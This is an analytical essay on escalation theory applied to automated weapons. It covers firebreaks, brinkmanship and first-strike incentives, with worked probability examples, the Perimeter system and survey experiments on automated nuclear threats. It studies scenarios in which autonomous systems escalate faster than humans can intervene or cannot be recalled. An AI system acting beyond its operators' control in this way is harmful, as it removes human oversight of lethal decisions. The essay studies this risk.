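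The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is the clearest example of a firebreak, a threshold so widely recognised that both sides can expect fighting to stop short of it. Kahn agreed that no other line in war was so easy to understand, but he expected it to weaken as nuclear weapons were used. He thought uncontrolled escalation more likely after the second or third nuclear weapon than after the first. He also warned that people can seldom restore such a convention once they have broken it.

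Schelling also treated each military act as a message. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he says that enemies communicate through their actions, so their proposals have to be simple and form a pattern. The opponent can see what a reply is for when it matches the provocation in kind and place. His example is the American bombing that followed the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which President Johnson announced as "limited and fitting". Schelling writes that almost everyone admired how well it fitted, and that the audience that mattered was the enemy.

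The example is stronger than he realized, because the attack that prompted the bombing never happened. North Vietnam's leaders received a carefully measured response to something they had not done.

Stephen Rosen's *Vietnam and Limited War Theory* objects more broadly that theorists such as Robert Osgood treated limited war as a bargaining tool and did not properly account for the military problems of fighting it. Soldiers under fire mostly shoot to stay alive. Their enemy may mistake an attempt to stop a gun from firing for a deliberate message, and that mistake is even more likely if a machine fired the shot.

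### Why limits fail

Richard Smoke compared five wars, from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War, in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977). He adopted Schelling's idea of conspicuous limits and asked why some failed to hold. Part of his answer is that a government crossing a limit can't foresee how its act and the opponent's reply will combine to create pressure for the next crossing. He also argued that governments reason from their assumptions about what the war is for and don't see that the opponent's are different.

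The Crimean War is one of his cases. In June 1853 Britain and France sent fleets towards the Dardanelles to support the Ottoman Empire against Russia, hoping that a show of force would be enough. The Ottomans and Russians were at war by November, when a Russian squadron destroyed an Ottoman one at Sinope. Much of the British press called this ordinary act of war a massacre. The allied fleets entered the Black Sea in January 1854, and Britain and France declared war in March. Each government had weeks to think between moves, yet they still ended up in a war that most of them had hoped to avoid.

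Robert Jervis explained some of these failures in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which draws on diplomatic history and psychological experiments. People fit new evidence to what they already expect, and they assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious to others. They also see the opponent as more united and deliberate than it is, so they mistake accidents and confusion for parts of a plan. Jervis did not conclude that leaders should always read an opponent charitably, because doing so is dangerous if the opponent really is bent on conquest. The evidence available in a crisis seldom settles whether it is.

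### What the theory assumes about time

The classical picture of escalation as a series of choices requires four conditions: moves are separate, each side observes a move before replying, someone can pause, and forces stop when told. The classical theorists did not take all four for granted, though critics sometimes write as if they did.

Schelling's theory depends most on separate moves, because his limits work only if people notice when a state crosses one. Kahn's depends on them less, since he described the paths up the ladder as "relatively continuous", and in one of his rungs, compound escalation, a state opens a second front elsewhere during the first crisis.

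Observation matters to both Schelling and Kahn. Schelling was puzzled that China entered the Korean War in secret. In a passage quoted in Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness*, he argues that a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN forces to stop, while a hidden one won surprise but could deter nobody. Kahn did not assume that every move would be visible, since his eighth rung includes violence through clandestine or unattributed channels. Sometimes a limit survives because both sides pretend not to have seen it broken. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. American officials who knew about it kept quiet to avoid pressure for a wider war, which required them to understand the situation well enough to ignore it.

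Schelling made clear that the theory of pauses depended on the speed of the war. He wrote that if cities were being lost at one a week, one a day or even one an hour, nobody could responsibly ignore the possibility of stopping the war, and no leader would turn "the dial to 'automatic'" while there was still a country to save. But in *The Strategy of Conflict* he warns that in a restrained nuclear war each side might have only "a brief and busy instant" to decide whether the war was still limited, and that twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact could ruin the chance to keep it limited. Kahn imagined slow-motion wars lasting weeks or months, but the top rung of his escalation ladder is a war that nobody is controlling.

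Schelling (1966) did not expect leaders to be calm. In *Arms and Influence*, he asked strategists to deter a considered decision as well as "a nervous, hot-headed, frightened, desperate decision", which he allowed a false alarm might cause.

Schelling thought that to be able to stop fighting on command, governments had to settle beforehand who would send and receive messages, on whose authority, and who would take over if those people were dead. In 1945, the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. Kahn's hopes for restraint after a nuclear exchange similarly depended on reliable command and control.

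Theorists mostly treated these conditions as things that might fail. York's *Escalation Without Intent* uses systems theory to argue that escalation can occur without anyone choosing it when a disturbance spreads faster than people can stabilise the situation, even if everyone is rational and follows procedure. The argument is conceptual and includes no count of cases, but it identifies the need to compare the time a disturbance takes to spread with the time people need to contain it.

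### Ball's objection

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, made the strongest Cold War criticism of these conditions in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). He argued that control would require equipment much more fragile than the missiles, including warning satellites and their ground stations, command posts, radio links to submarines and the hot line. A few nuclear explosions could destroy or disable much of it, partly through electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude explosion that damages electronics over a wide area. Fairly early in a nuclear war, strikes would become badly coordinated, and leaders would no longer know what had been hit or be able to agree on a settlement.

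Ball also doubted that the Soviet Union would recognise the limits that American planners had in mind. Slow, selective exchanges had little place in Soviet military doctrine. Even an attack confined to missile silos could kill millions of people through fallout, and the government of the country attacked might not see it as limited.

Defenders of control replied that governments could strengthen the equipment, and the Reagan administration made this a priority in October 1981. Albert Wohlstetter and Richard Brody argued in 1987 that control could be useful after a small attack even if it could not survive the largest possible one. An attacker who wanted to keep a war limited would also have good reason to spare the other side's leaders. Schelling had made a similar point using the example of General Winfield Scott, who halted outside Mexico City in 1847 partly because an advance might scatter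 the officials and leave nobody to negotiate with. Kahn attacked the view that an uncontrollable war was more humane because it made war unthinkable. A participant in early crisis games recalled in a WGBH interview that the players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons.

These replies weaken Ball's conclusion for small attacks that leave command systems alone, but do little to weaken it for a large exchange. Nobody has tested either case. In Ball's account, leaders lose control because explosions cut their communications, and better equipment might have helped them. In a machine-speed exchange of conventional weapons, orders may arrive too late even if communications work perfectly.

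### Ten exchanges in ten days, or in ten seconds

Suppose two countries, A and B, face each other across a river 300 metres wide. Each has an automated post on its bank with a jammer, a gun and short-range rockets, and keeps missiles further back. An exchange is an act by A and a reply by B. A bullet travelling at 900 m/s crosses the river in a third of a second, so a shot and a return shot fit into one second.

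| Exchange | What happens | Threshold or signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's drone crosses the river and B jams it | None, since both sides do this regularly |
| 2 | A jams B's border radar and B jams A's | Signal: B replies only in kind |
| 3 | Each shoots down one of the other's drones over the river | Threshold: first shots |
| 4 | Each fires at the gun on the opposite bank | Threshold: fire across the border |
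| 5 | A's fire kills two soldiers and B's kills one | Threshold: first deaths |
| 6 | A fires again and B does not reply | Signal: B offers to stop |
| 7 | A fires again and B answers with rockets | Threshold: heavier weapons |
| 8 | Each hits the other's rocket launcher but spares the headquarters beside it | Signal: command is off limits |
| 9 | Each launches a missile at an air-defence radar 40 km inland | Threshold: fighting beyond the border |
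| 10 | Each launches a missile at an airfield | Threshold: attacks on main forces |

If the exchange takes ten days, the governments have nine pauses in which to stop. By the fifth evening, both governments know that soldiers have died and roughly how. On the sixth day, A's scouts can see that B's gun still works and its rockets are loaded, and B's ambassador can explain why B isn't firing them. A's leaders may still decide to fire on the seventh day, as governments did in the Crimean case, but they will know that B chose to hold its fire and that they are rejecting a chance to stop.

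If the escalation takes ten seconds, an alert soldier at A's post might react to the first alarm after a second or two. Someone who needs five seconds to find out what the alarm means will learn of the first shots, the first fire across the border and the first deaths all at once. Switching off A's post at that moment would stop only A's fire. The first report to reach either capital, minutes later, will probably describe a missile attack on an inland radar. The steps that led to the attack will be in the computers' records, if those survive. A missile flying at 800 m/s takes 50 seconds to cover 40 km, so the missiles launched in the last two exchanges will still be in the air when the ten seconds end. People could prevent those hits, but only if the missiles can be aborted in flight and somebody gives the order in time.

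Nobody is reading the signals, and although A's computer has recorded that the headquarters is undamaged, it will infer nothing about B's intentions unless a programmer anticipated the case. The matching reply in the second exchange, jamming, may not even register as an act. In *Evaluating Escalation*, a survey of foreign policy experts in several countries, acts ranked higher on the ladder the more visible and physically present they were, and jamming is neither visible nor physically present.

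B's silence in the sixth exchange is a harder case, because A's system certainly detects it. The trouble is that a gun also goes silent when it is reloading, broken or out of ammunition. Suppose that A's analysts initially put the chance that B wants to stop at 30 percent, and that B would certainly hold fire if it did. A working gun whose owner wants to fight on would rarely stay silent for a whole day, say 10 percent of the time, but would often be silent for a second, say 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B wants to stop, given its silence, is

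$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81 \quad \text{after a day, and} \quad \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.35 \quad \text{after a second.}$$

The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. Restraint is informative only if it lasts longer than the ordinary gaps in firing, and at machine speed it may not. Even if A's analysts later establish that B's gun was loaded and working, they will still have to ask whether someone in B chose to hold fire or the software had a rule against firing near a village.

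Speed can also help limit escalation. A clash that lasts ten seconds may kill only a few people, and it ends before armies can mobilise or newspapers can demand revenge. The governments can then spend days deciding what it meant, as long as their automated forces have stopped.

### Reading an act that nobody ordered

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) examines what governments might decide in five scenarios based on real crises and on weapons that already existed, at least as prototypes. The scenarios show that the same excuse can have opposite effects, but not how often governments would react in a given way.

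In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians through Turkish airspace. Russia says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey asks the United States, its NATO ally, to take military action. Leys thinks Washington could use the possible malfunction to avoid doing so, by arguing that an accident neither requires nor justifies a military response. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," he writes. He adds that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway, particularly if they think their credibility is at stake.

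Another scenario begins with a Chinese drone harassing an American fighter over the South China Sea. One of the fighter's autonomous escorts classifies the drone as a threat and rams it. Both governments complain and send more unmanned patrols. Leys expects less pressure to escalate than if a pilot had died, and compares the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. But because losing a machine does leaders so little harm, they may send patrols they would not have risked with pilots. He concludes that such crises may become more likely and less dangerous. Whether the overall danger rises or falls depends on how many more incidents there are, which cannot be estimated from the scenario.

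The most pessimistic scenario starts with an autonomous American aircraft attacking an autonomous Chinese air-defence system whose radar it has classified as hostile. The clash destroys both machines and their records, so neither government can show why its own system acted. Each accuses the other, and a war begins in which both lose most of their military communications in the region. After two weeks they agree to a ceasefire. An American submersible that has not received notice of it then sinks a Chinese cruiser, and the Americans have to admit that they cannot recall their other submersibles. China breaks off the talks. A government cannot credibly promise that the fighting is over if it cannot stop weapons this dangerous. Japanese soldiers who fought on after 1945 could do too little harm to endanger the peace in this way.

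In the Turkish case, the United States accepts the accident because it already wants to avoid a war. In the case that ends in war, months of tension have given each side reason to suspect the other, and neither has evidence that might change its mind. Jervis's work would predict this. Governments tend to see an opponent as united and deliberate, so they find "our software did it" hard to believe. They also know that a deliberate attacker could say the same, and the excuse would probably work less well the second time.

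### Restraint written in advance

Programmed restraint might be a better signal than human restraint. Frightened people break rules, and so do commanders who think they know better, but a gun programmed never to fire across a river will hold its fire as reliably in a crisis as on a quiet day. An opponent who has watched it do so through months of provocation has evidence of restraint that a diplomat's assurance could not provide.

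Schelling's experiments offer some support for announcing limits in advance. In one game, two players had to pick the same letter without communicating, but one had proposed R before the referee imposed silence. Eight of the nine people playing the other side chose R, even though they had agreed to nothing and many letters might have suited them better. Schelling infers that a proposal can coordinate both sides as long as the other has heard it. By the same logic, a government could announce its weapons' limits in peacetime, without a treaty, and an opponent would know what it meant when they stopped firing.

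There are good objections to predictable limits. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one, and an enemy who knows that a gun will not fire across the river can safely place artillery on the far bank. The owner can also change the software overnight without outsiders noticing, and months of observed restraint would then be a poor guide to how the weapon will behave. Governments may not want to announce limits, either. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limited nuclear war because American leaders would be readier to use nuclear weapons if they expected the war to stay limited.

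The case for programmed restraint is therefore strongest for the all-or-nothing limits that Schelling favoured. An opponent can see whether a gun fires across the river, but it cannot easily check whether the gun's replies are "proportionate", because it would have to know how the programmers measured proportion. If both posts in the example had followed the simple rule, the exchange of fire would have ended over the water, with two drones lost and nobody dead. If only B's post had followed it, B's gun would have stayed silent from the fourth exchange onwards. A's leaders could later have recognised the silence as restraint, but A's gun would have kept firing until then.

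## Threats that leave something to chance, and what automation does to them

A gun that never fires across a river helps limit a conflict because the other side can predict what it will do. Schelling also found a use for danger that nobody can fully predict. The problem he addressed was that few opponents will believe a government that threatens them with a nuclear war neither side would survive. Saying only that it might retaliate doesn't help, because the government is then admitting that it could still choose not to.

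### A risk that both sides share

Schelling instead proposed threatening a risk of war that neither side fully controls. He compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it may tip over, the other has a reason to row.

The risk is believable because war could start without anybody choosing it. In a crisis, forces go on alert, warnings are ambiguous, and a government's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where somebody may slip despite every effort not to and drag down whoever is roped to him.

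Conventional fighting can create the same risk. Schelling argued that the threat of a limited war could deter the Soviet Union even if the West had little hope of winning it, because any such war might grow into a general one. A side that was losing might even want to keep the chance of all-out war moderate but above zero. Brinkmanship conflicts with escalation control because a government practising brinkmanship deliberately gives up some control to frighten its opponent.

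The risk has to be small at first. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day, with a known chance of starting total war. The owner cannot stop it, and it runs until the opponent meets the owner's demands. If the daily chance is too high, war may start before the opponent can comply. A small chance also protects an owner who has misjudged the opponent, for example by threatening one that can't restrain its own allies. In another of Schelling's examples, the risk is 1 percent a week, so the total takes about ten weeks to reach 10 percent.

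The Cuban missile crisis is the standard historical case. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) treats the American naval blockade as a fairly safe first step that became more dangerous each day. On 27 October 1962 a local Soviet commander shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, having read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. In one account of that night, American aircraft dropped flares near a surfaced Soviet submarine to photograph it. Its captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order. The Americans did not know that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo.

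Dixit, McAdams and Skeath model the crisis as a game of 13 steps, one for each day. Each day either side can concede. If neither does, war may break out, with a probability that rises daily. Neither side knows how much the other fears war, but a side that fears it more will concede earlier, so the longer a side holds out, the more stubborn it is likely to be. They set the risk at 1 percent on the first day and at 20 percent or more by the middle of the crisis, and raise it sharply in the last two days. The overall probability of war comes to nearly 60 percent. They call their inputs guesses, and any model with several days at 20 percent or more will produce a large total.

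The people running a risk may not know its size. On the day the blockade of Cuba began, President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst in one of the working groups, put it between 0.1 and 1 percent. He reasoned that the Soviet Union was so much weaker in nuclear weapons that it would have to back down. He later decided that his superiors had been right, and that people at his level had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

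Dixit and colleagues advise anyone practising brinkmanship to start small, raise the risk gradually, and be able to reduce it quickly if the opponent gives in. An opponent gains nothing by complying if the danger continues. They think this may have been a problem in 1962, because Soviet leaders had reason to wonder whether Kennedy could restrain generals who wanted to attack Cuba regardless.

### The driver without a steering wheel

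In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other watches, because only the other can then prevent a crash. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) lists this kind of irrevocable commitment as one of four ways to make a threat plausible. Threateners can also stake something they would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

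Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken leaves nothing to chance. The trick works if the other driver sees it and can still swerve. But if the other driver isn't looking, or has thrown theirs away too, the two will certainly crash. Two people in a rocking boat can both change their minds after the first scare, which they will probably survive.

Automation can serve either kind of threat. Schelling's black box is an automatic device, and in a footnote he suggests that a more automatic mechanism may be less risky. An opponent who knows the owner cannot switch the mechanism off has less reason to hold out hoping the owner will lose his nerve, so the dangerous period may be shorter.

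This is a good argument for some automatic threats, but it relies on how Schelling designed the box. Both sides know the odds, the wheel spins only once a day, and the box stops when the opponent complies. With automated weapons in combat, nobody knows the odds, and the pace depends partly on how fast the enemy fires. When the enemy gives way, the weapons will stop only if their software can detect it.

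### How much risk is worth running

Suppose that a government must either yield or stand firm. If it stands firm, it suffers disaster with probability *p* and otherwise wins. Let *W*, *Y* and *D* be the values it places on winning, yielding and disaster. Standing firm has the better average result if

$$(1-p)W + pD > Y, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \frac{W-Y}{W-D}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, a concept associated with Ellsberg. In his blackmail lecture, it is the highest chance of punishment at which it still makes sense for the victim of a threat to resist rather than comply. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, uses the term for a government deciding whether to wait or launch a nuclear attack, where it is the chance of being attacked above which striking first looks better. The formula has the same form, with continued peace replacing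 winning, striking first replacing yielding, and being struck first replacing disaster.

A government's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it should accept rather than yield. If it values winning at 10, yielding at 0 and disaster at −90, that risk is 10 divided by 100, or 10 percent. If it values disaster at −990 instead, it should accept only 1 percent. Each side can calculate its own critical risk but has to guess the other's values, so brinkmanship becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk.

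The following numbers illustrate what speed does and are not an estimate for any real weapon. Suppose that each exchange of fire has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leading to disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* exchanges is

$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

This reaches 10 percent after about 105 exchanges and 63 percent after 1,000.

| Pace of the fighting | Time until the total risk is 10 percent | Time until it is 63 percent |
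|---|---|---|
| One exchange a day | About three and a half months | About two years and nine months |
| One exchange an hour | Over four days | About six weeks |
| One exchange a second | 1 minute 45 seconds | Under 17 minutes |

At one exchange a day, leaders can stop whenever they like. They need to consider only whether the next 0.1 percent risk is worth taking, because they have already survived the earlier ones. They can still decide badly, because judging each small risk separately can lead them to accept a total risk far higher than they would have agreed to at the start.

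At one exchange a second, 100 exchanges may take place before a commander receives a first report, and 1,000 before political leaders have met. If nobody can intervene before then, switching on the system means accepting all 1,000 exchanges in a single decision. With the values above, that gamble is worth about −53 on average, compared with 0 for yielding. A government that would sensibly have risked one exchange, or even fifty, should not risk 1,000.

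Brinkmanship therefore requires leaders to add risk in small amounts and to be able to stop. Speed itself does no harm if each exchange carries correspondingly less risk, because the danger depends on how much risk builds up before somebody can intervene. If each fast exchange is a minor bout of jamming with a 0.001 percent chance of disaster, 1,000 of them carry a risk of only about 1 percent.

The total also depends on the assumption that the exchanges are independent. If the danger comes from one hidden flaw in the software, the flaw may appear in the first few exchanges or not at all, and the total would be lower. If each exchange makes the next more dangerous, as Dixit and colleagues assume about the days of the Cuban crisis, the total would be higher. Leaders will not have a good figure to put into the formula in either case. In a passage collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn wrote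 that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong".

### When both sides automate

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, argues in *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) that automation on both sides combines the rocking boat (a shared risk of disaster) with the missing steering wheel (the inability to back down). He imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine" that can escalate a confrontation by itself. He expects that if both sides can act faster than a human decision-maker, they will feel pressure to build such machines.

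Automated weapons leave something to chance before anyone switches them on, because their owners cannot be sure what they will do. This is partly because people struggle to explain how modern AI systems reach decisions. Payne thinks this uncertainty should make both governments cautious, and he calls it "a force for stability". But once a government has switched on a machine it can't override, it has given away the decision to escalate. If its opponent has done the same, the two are like drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels, and there may be no one in control on either side whom the danger could frighten into backing down.

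Payne argues that nobody can tell when a machine would back down, because machines are not intimidated or afraid in the way people are. He does not claim that they would inevitably escalate to total destruction. Fear is useful in brinkmanship because it makes leaders reconsider. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that emotions also introduce chance into nuclear bargaining, in ways that theories of rational deterrence do not predict. A frightened leader may therefore give way sooner than a calculation would suggest, or may lash out.

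Although a machine feels no fear, programmers could tell it to cease fire after a certain number of exchanges or losses, which would limit the total risk. But an opponent who discovers that the system stops firing after 50 exchanges has a reason to hold out for 51, so each owner is tempted to set the limit high or keep it secret. Payne describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. If pedestrians knew that a car would always stop for them, they could step into the road whenever they liked. Jaguar Land Rover gave an experimental car cartoon-like eyes that follow people at crossings, and Payne thinks the eyes work by making people less sure that the car will stop.

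His argument is a thought experiment, with no evidence about how real systems behave. It applies best to machines that nobody can override and that may choose how far to escalate, such as a network that controls jammers, guns and longer-range missiles. The owner of such a network may lose the ability to override it simply because the exchange is too fast.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known example of partly automated nuclear retaliation, a system called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leaders. If it could not, it treated them as dead and gave officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

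On this account the sensors never made the final decision, but sources disagree about whether they could have in some other mode. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), writes that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system but chose one with people in the bunker. Former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War gave conflicting accounts. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check how Russia has changed it since the 1980s.

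People also disagree about whether Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it did, because leaders who received an ambiguous warning could wait, knowing that their country could retaliate even if they died. On this view, an automated system gave people more time to decide. Critics worry about what happens if the sensors and communications fail together, for instance after an accidental explosion. The officers in the bunker were the safeguard against that, but they would have had very little information.

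Perimeter was a poor tool for brinkmanship because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a threat cannot frighten an opponent who doesn't know about it. Kahn noted that a driver who throws away his steering wheel in a game of chicken has a problem if the other driver isn't watching.

A government could advertise such a system next time. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that states may automate nuclear launches, or threaten to, because they think it will help them coerce others. They expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to take such risks.

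### Do automated threats work?

No government is known to have used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin publicly warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Every participant first read a version in which the warning does not mention nuclear weapons.

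Respondents then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed the line. Some read that the launch remained under human control, while others read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. The second group also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether the UK should cross it anyway.

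The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first, with 800 members of the public, the text stated outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the second and third experiments, which made the two threats more alike and a difference harder to find. Because only 117 Members of Parliament took part in the third, each read both explicit threats, in random order.

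The table compares the automated threat with the same threat under human control.

| Sample | Nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross it | Accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Seemed more likely, by 12 percentage points | Lower | Seemed more likely, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Seemed more likely | Lower, but not significantly | Seemed more likely |
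| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Lower, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 percent of those who read the human-controlled threat.

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought nuclear use likely if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent after an explicit threat, while support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made members of the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons.

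The results for automation do not fit well with the theory that an automated threat works because people think it more likely to be carried out. The public did think it more likely, but in the second experiment they were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, although they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them.

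The difference could also be due to chance. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, and on the full seven-point scale the difference was only 0.18 points. The MPs had also read both threats, so they could see what had changed and might have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research which found that respondents seldom do this, so it is probably a minor problem. The results are reasonable evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective in some circumstances, but weak evidence about why.

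### From nuclear threats to conventional fighting

Schwartz and Horowitz did not test conventional threats, but they suggest that their results may be relevant to them. The closest parallel is a government deciding whether to send ships past a coastal battery that it knows is automatic. Like the MPs, its leaders have time to read about the system and think before acting, and they might be more cautious than if an officer controlled the battery.

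Automating conventional weapons would probably have a smaller effect in practice. Automation makes a nuclear threat more credible because a sane leader might otherwise refuse to carry it out. Few people doubt that an officer would return fire at a ship, so automating that response adds less credibility. An opponent can also test a conventional system with a cheap drone, which nobody would try with a nuclear one. Survey respondents were also told that the system was definitely on, whereas real governments would have to work that out from outside.

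The survey measured opinions about a threat, so it also cannot show how often automated weapons would misread each other once shooting starts, how quickly an exchange would grow, or whether anyone could stop it. The scenario automated only one side, and the MPs were choosing for a NATO whose forces still waited for orders. The experiment therefore did not cover Payne's case, in which the weapons on both sides are already acting autonomously.

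## The pressure to strike first and to delegate authority in advance

In brinkmanship, growing danger gives both sides a reason to back down, but it can also give each a reason to attack first. In writing about the second incentive, the classical theorists treated lack of time as a danger in itself. Their work helps explain why governments might give machines authority they would rather keep themselves.

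### Fear of the other side's fear

Suppose a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking this. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could multiply until two sides that both preferred peace went to war.

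A simple model shows what the fear depends on. Striking first costs a government *L*₁ whatever the other side does, and being struck first costs it *L*₂. Waiting costs nothing if the other side waits too. If the government thinks it will be attacked with probability *p*, waiting costs it *pL*₂ on average, so striking first looks better when

$$pL_2 > L_1, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L_1}{L_2}.$$

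This is Ellsberg's critical risk with peace valued at zero. If *L*₁ is 40 and *L*₂ is 50, the government should strike only if it is more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming. If *L*₂ rises to 200, that threshold falls to 20 percent because waiting has become much more dangerous, even though striking first is no more attractive in itself. If *L*₂ is no greater than *L*₁, the government never does better by striking first.

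Suppose that country A sees a 15 percent chance that country B simply wants war, and a 10 percent chance that B will attack because it wrongly thinks A wants war. Together, these give a 23.5 percent chance of attack, which is above the 20 percent trigger but far below the 80 percent one. A also knows that B can make the same calculation about A.

Schelling found that perfectly calculating players would switch abruptly from waiting to attacking rather than spiral gradually toward an attack. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking against its own interest, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent for each side, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both plan to wait. If it is 80 percent, planning to wait is worth 0.04 and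 attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch happens when either side's chance passes 50 percent, and further guesses about what the other side is guessing make no difference.

A spiral can develop if people shoot out of nervousness, or if they rely on a warning system that makes mistakes. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If government A becomes more afraid of a surprise attack, it will demand less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Government B then has reason to lower its own standard of evidence, so both end up in more danger even though each is behaving sensibly.

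Schelling concluded that two sides might be better off with no warning systems at all if they were equally unlikely to attack on purpose and valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. A country could also gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. An agreement to be slower to shoot is harder to enforce, because neither side can see how long the other will wait to be sure.

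### When waiting becomes expensive

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this problem "the dynamics of mutual alarm". Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026) reproduces much of his discussion, which begins with the railways of 1914. The railways could carry an army to the frontier in a few days, but only on a timetable so complicated that stopping was dangerous. Russia could mobilise against Austria alone without threatening Germany, but it could not then switch to full mobilisation and would be exposed if Germany attacked. Full mobilisation was safer for Russia, but it gave Germany a reason to mobilise too.

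Nuclear bombers posed a similar problem. They could escape an attack by taking off, but if their commanders recalled them, they came back less ready than before because they were short of fuel and their crews were tired. A leader who had ordered them into the air as a precaution might therefore feel pressure to use them.

Wars that begin because each side fears the other is about to attack seem to be rare. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders may hold back because attacking first does political damage that a purely military calculation leaves out, and this damage increases *L*₁. Reiter's count is good evidence that fear alone seldom starts a war, but none of his cases was between two nuclear powers with minutes to decide.

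Faster weapons widen the gap between *L*₁ and *L*₂ when they can destroy forces that would otherwise have time to escape or fire back. A slow weapon can have the same effect if the victim gets little warning. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks nearby. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. A government that fears such an attack has to disperse its bombers, keep them on alert or consider using them early. Weapon speed matters much less against a submarine that the enemy can't find. Fast interceptors may even narrow the gap by making a first strike less effective.

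Protecting one's own forces does the most to reduce the other side's incentive to strike first. In the earlier case, *L*₁ is 40, *L*₂ is 200 and A will strike at 20 percent. If A moves its missiles to submarines, it will lose less in a surprise attack, which might reduce *L*₂ to 160 but would raise A's trigger only to 25 percent. If B moves its missiles to submarines, A can no longer disarm B by striking first, so *L*₁ might rise to 190 and A's trigger to 95 percent.

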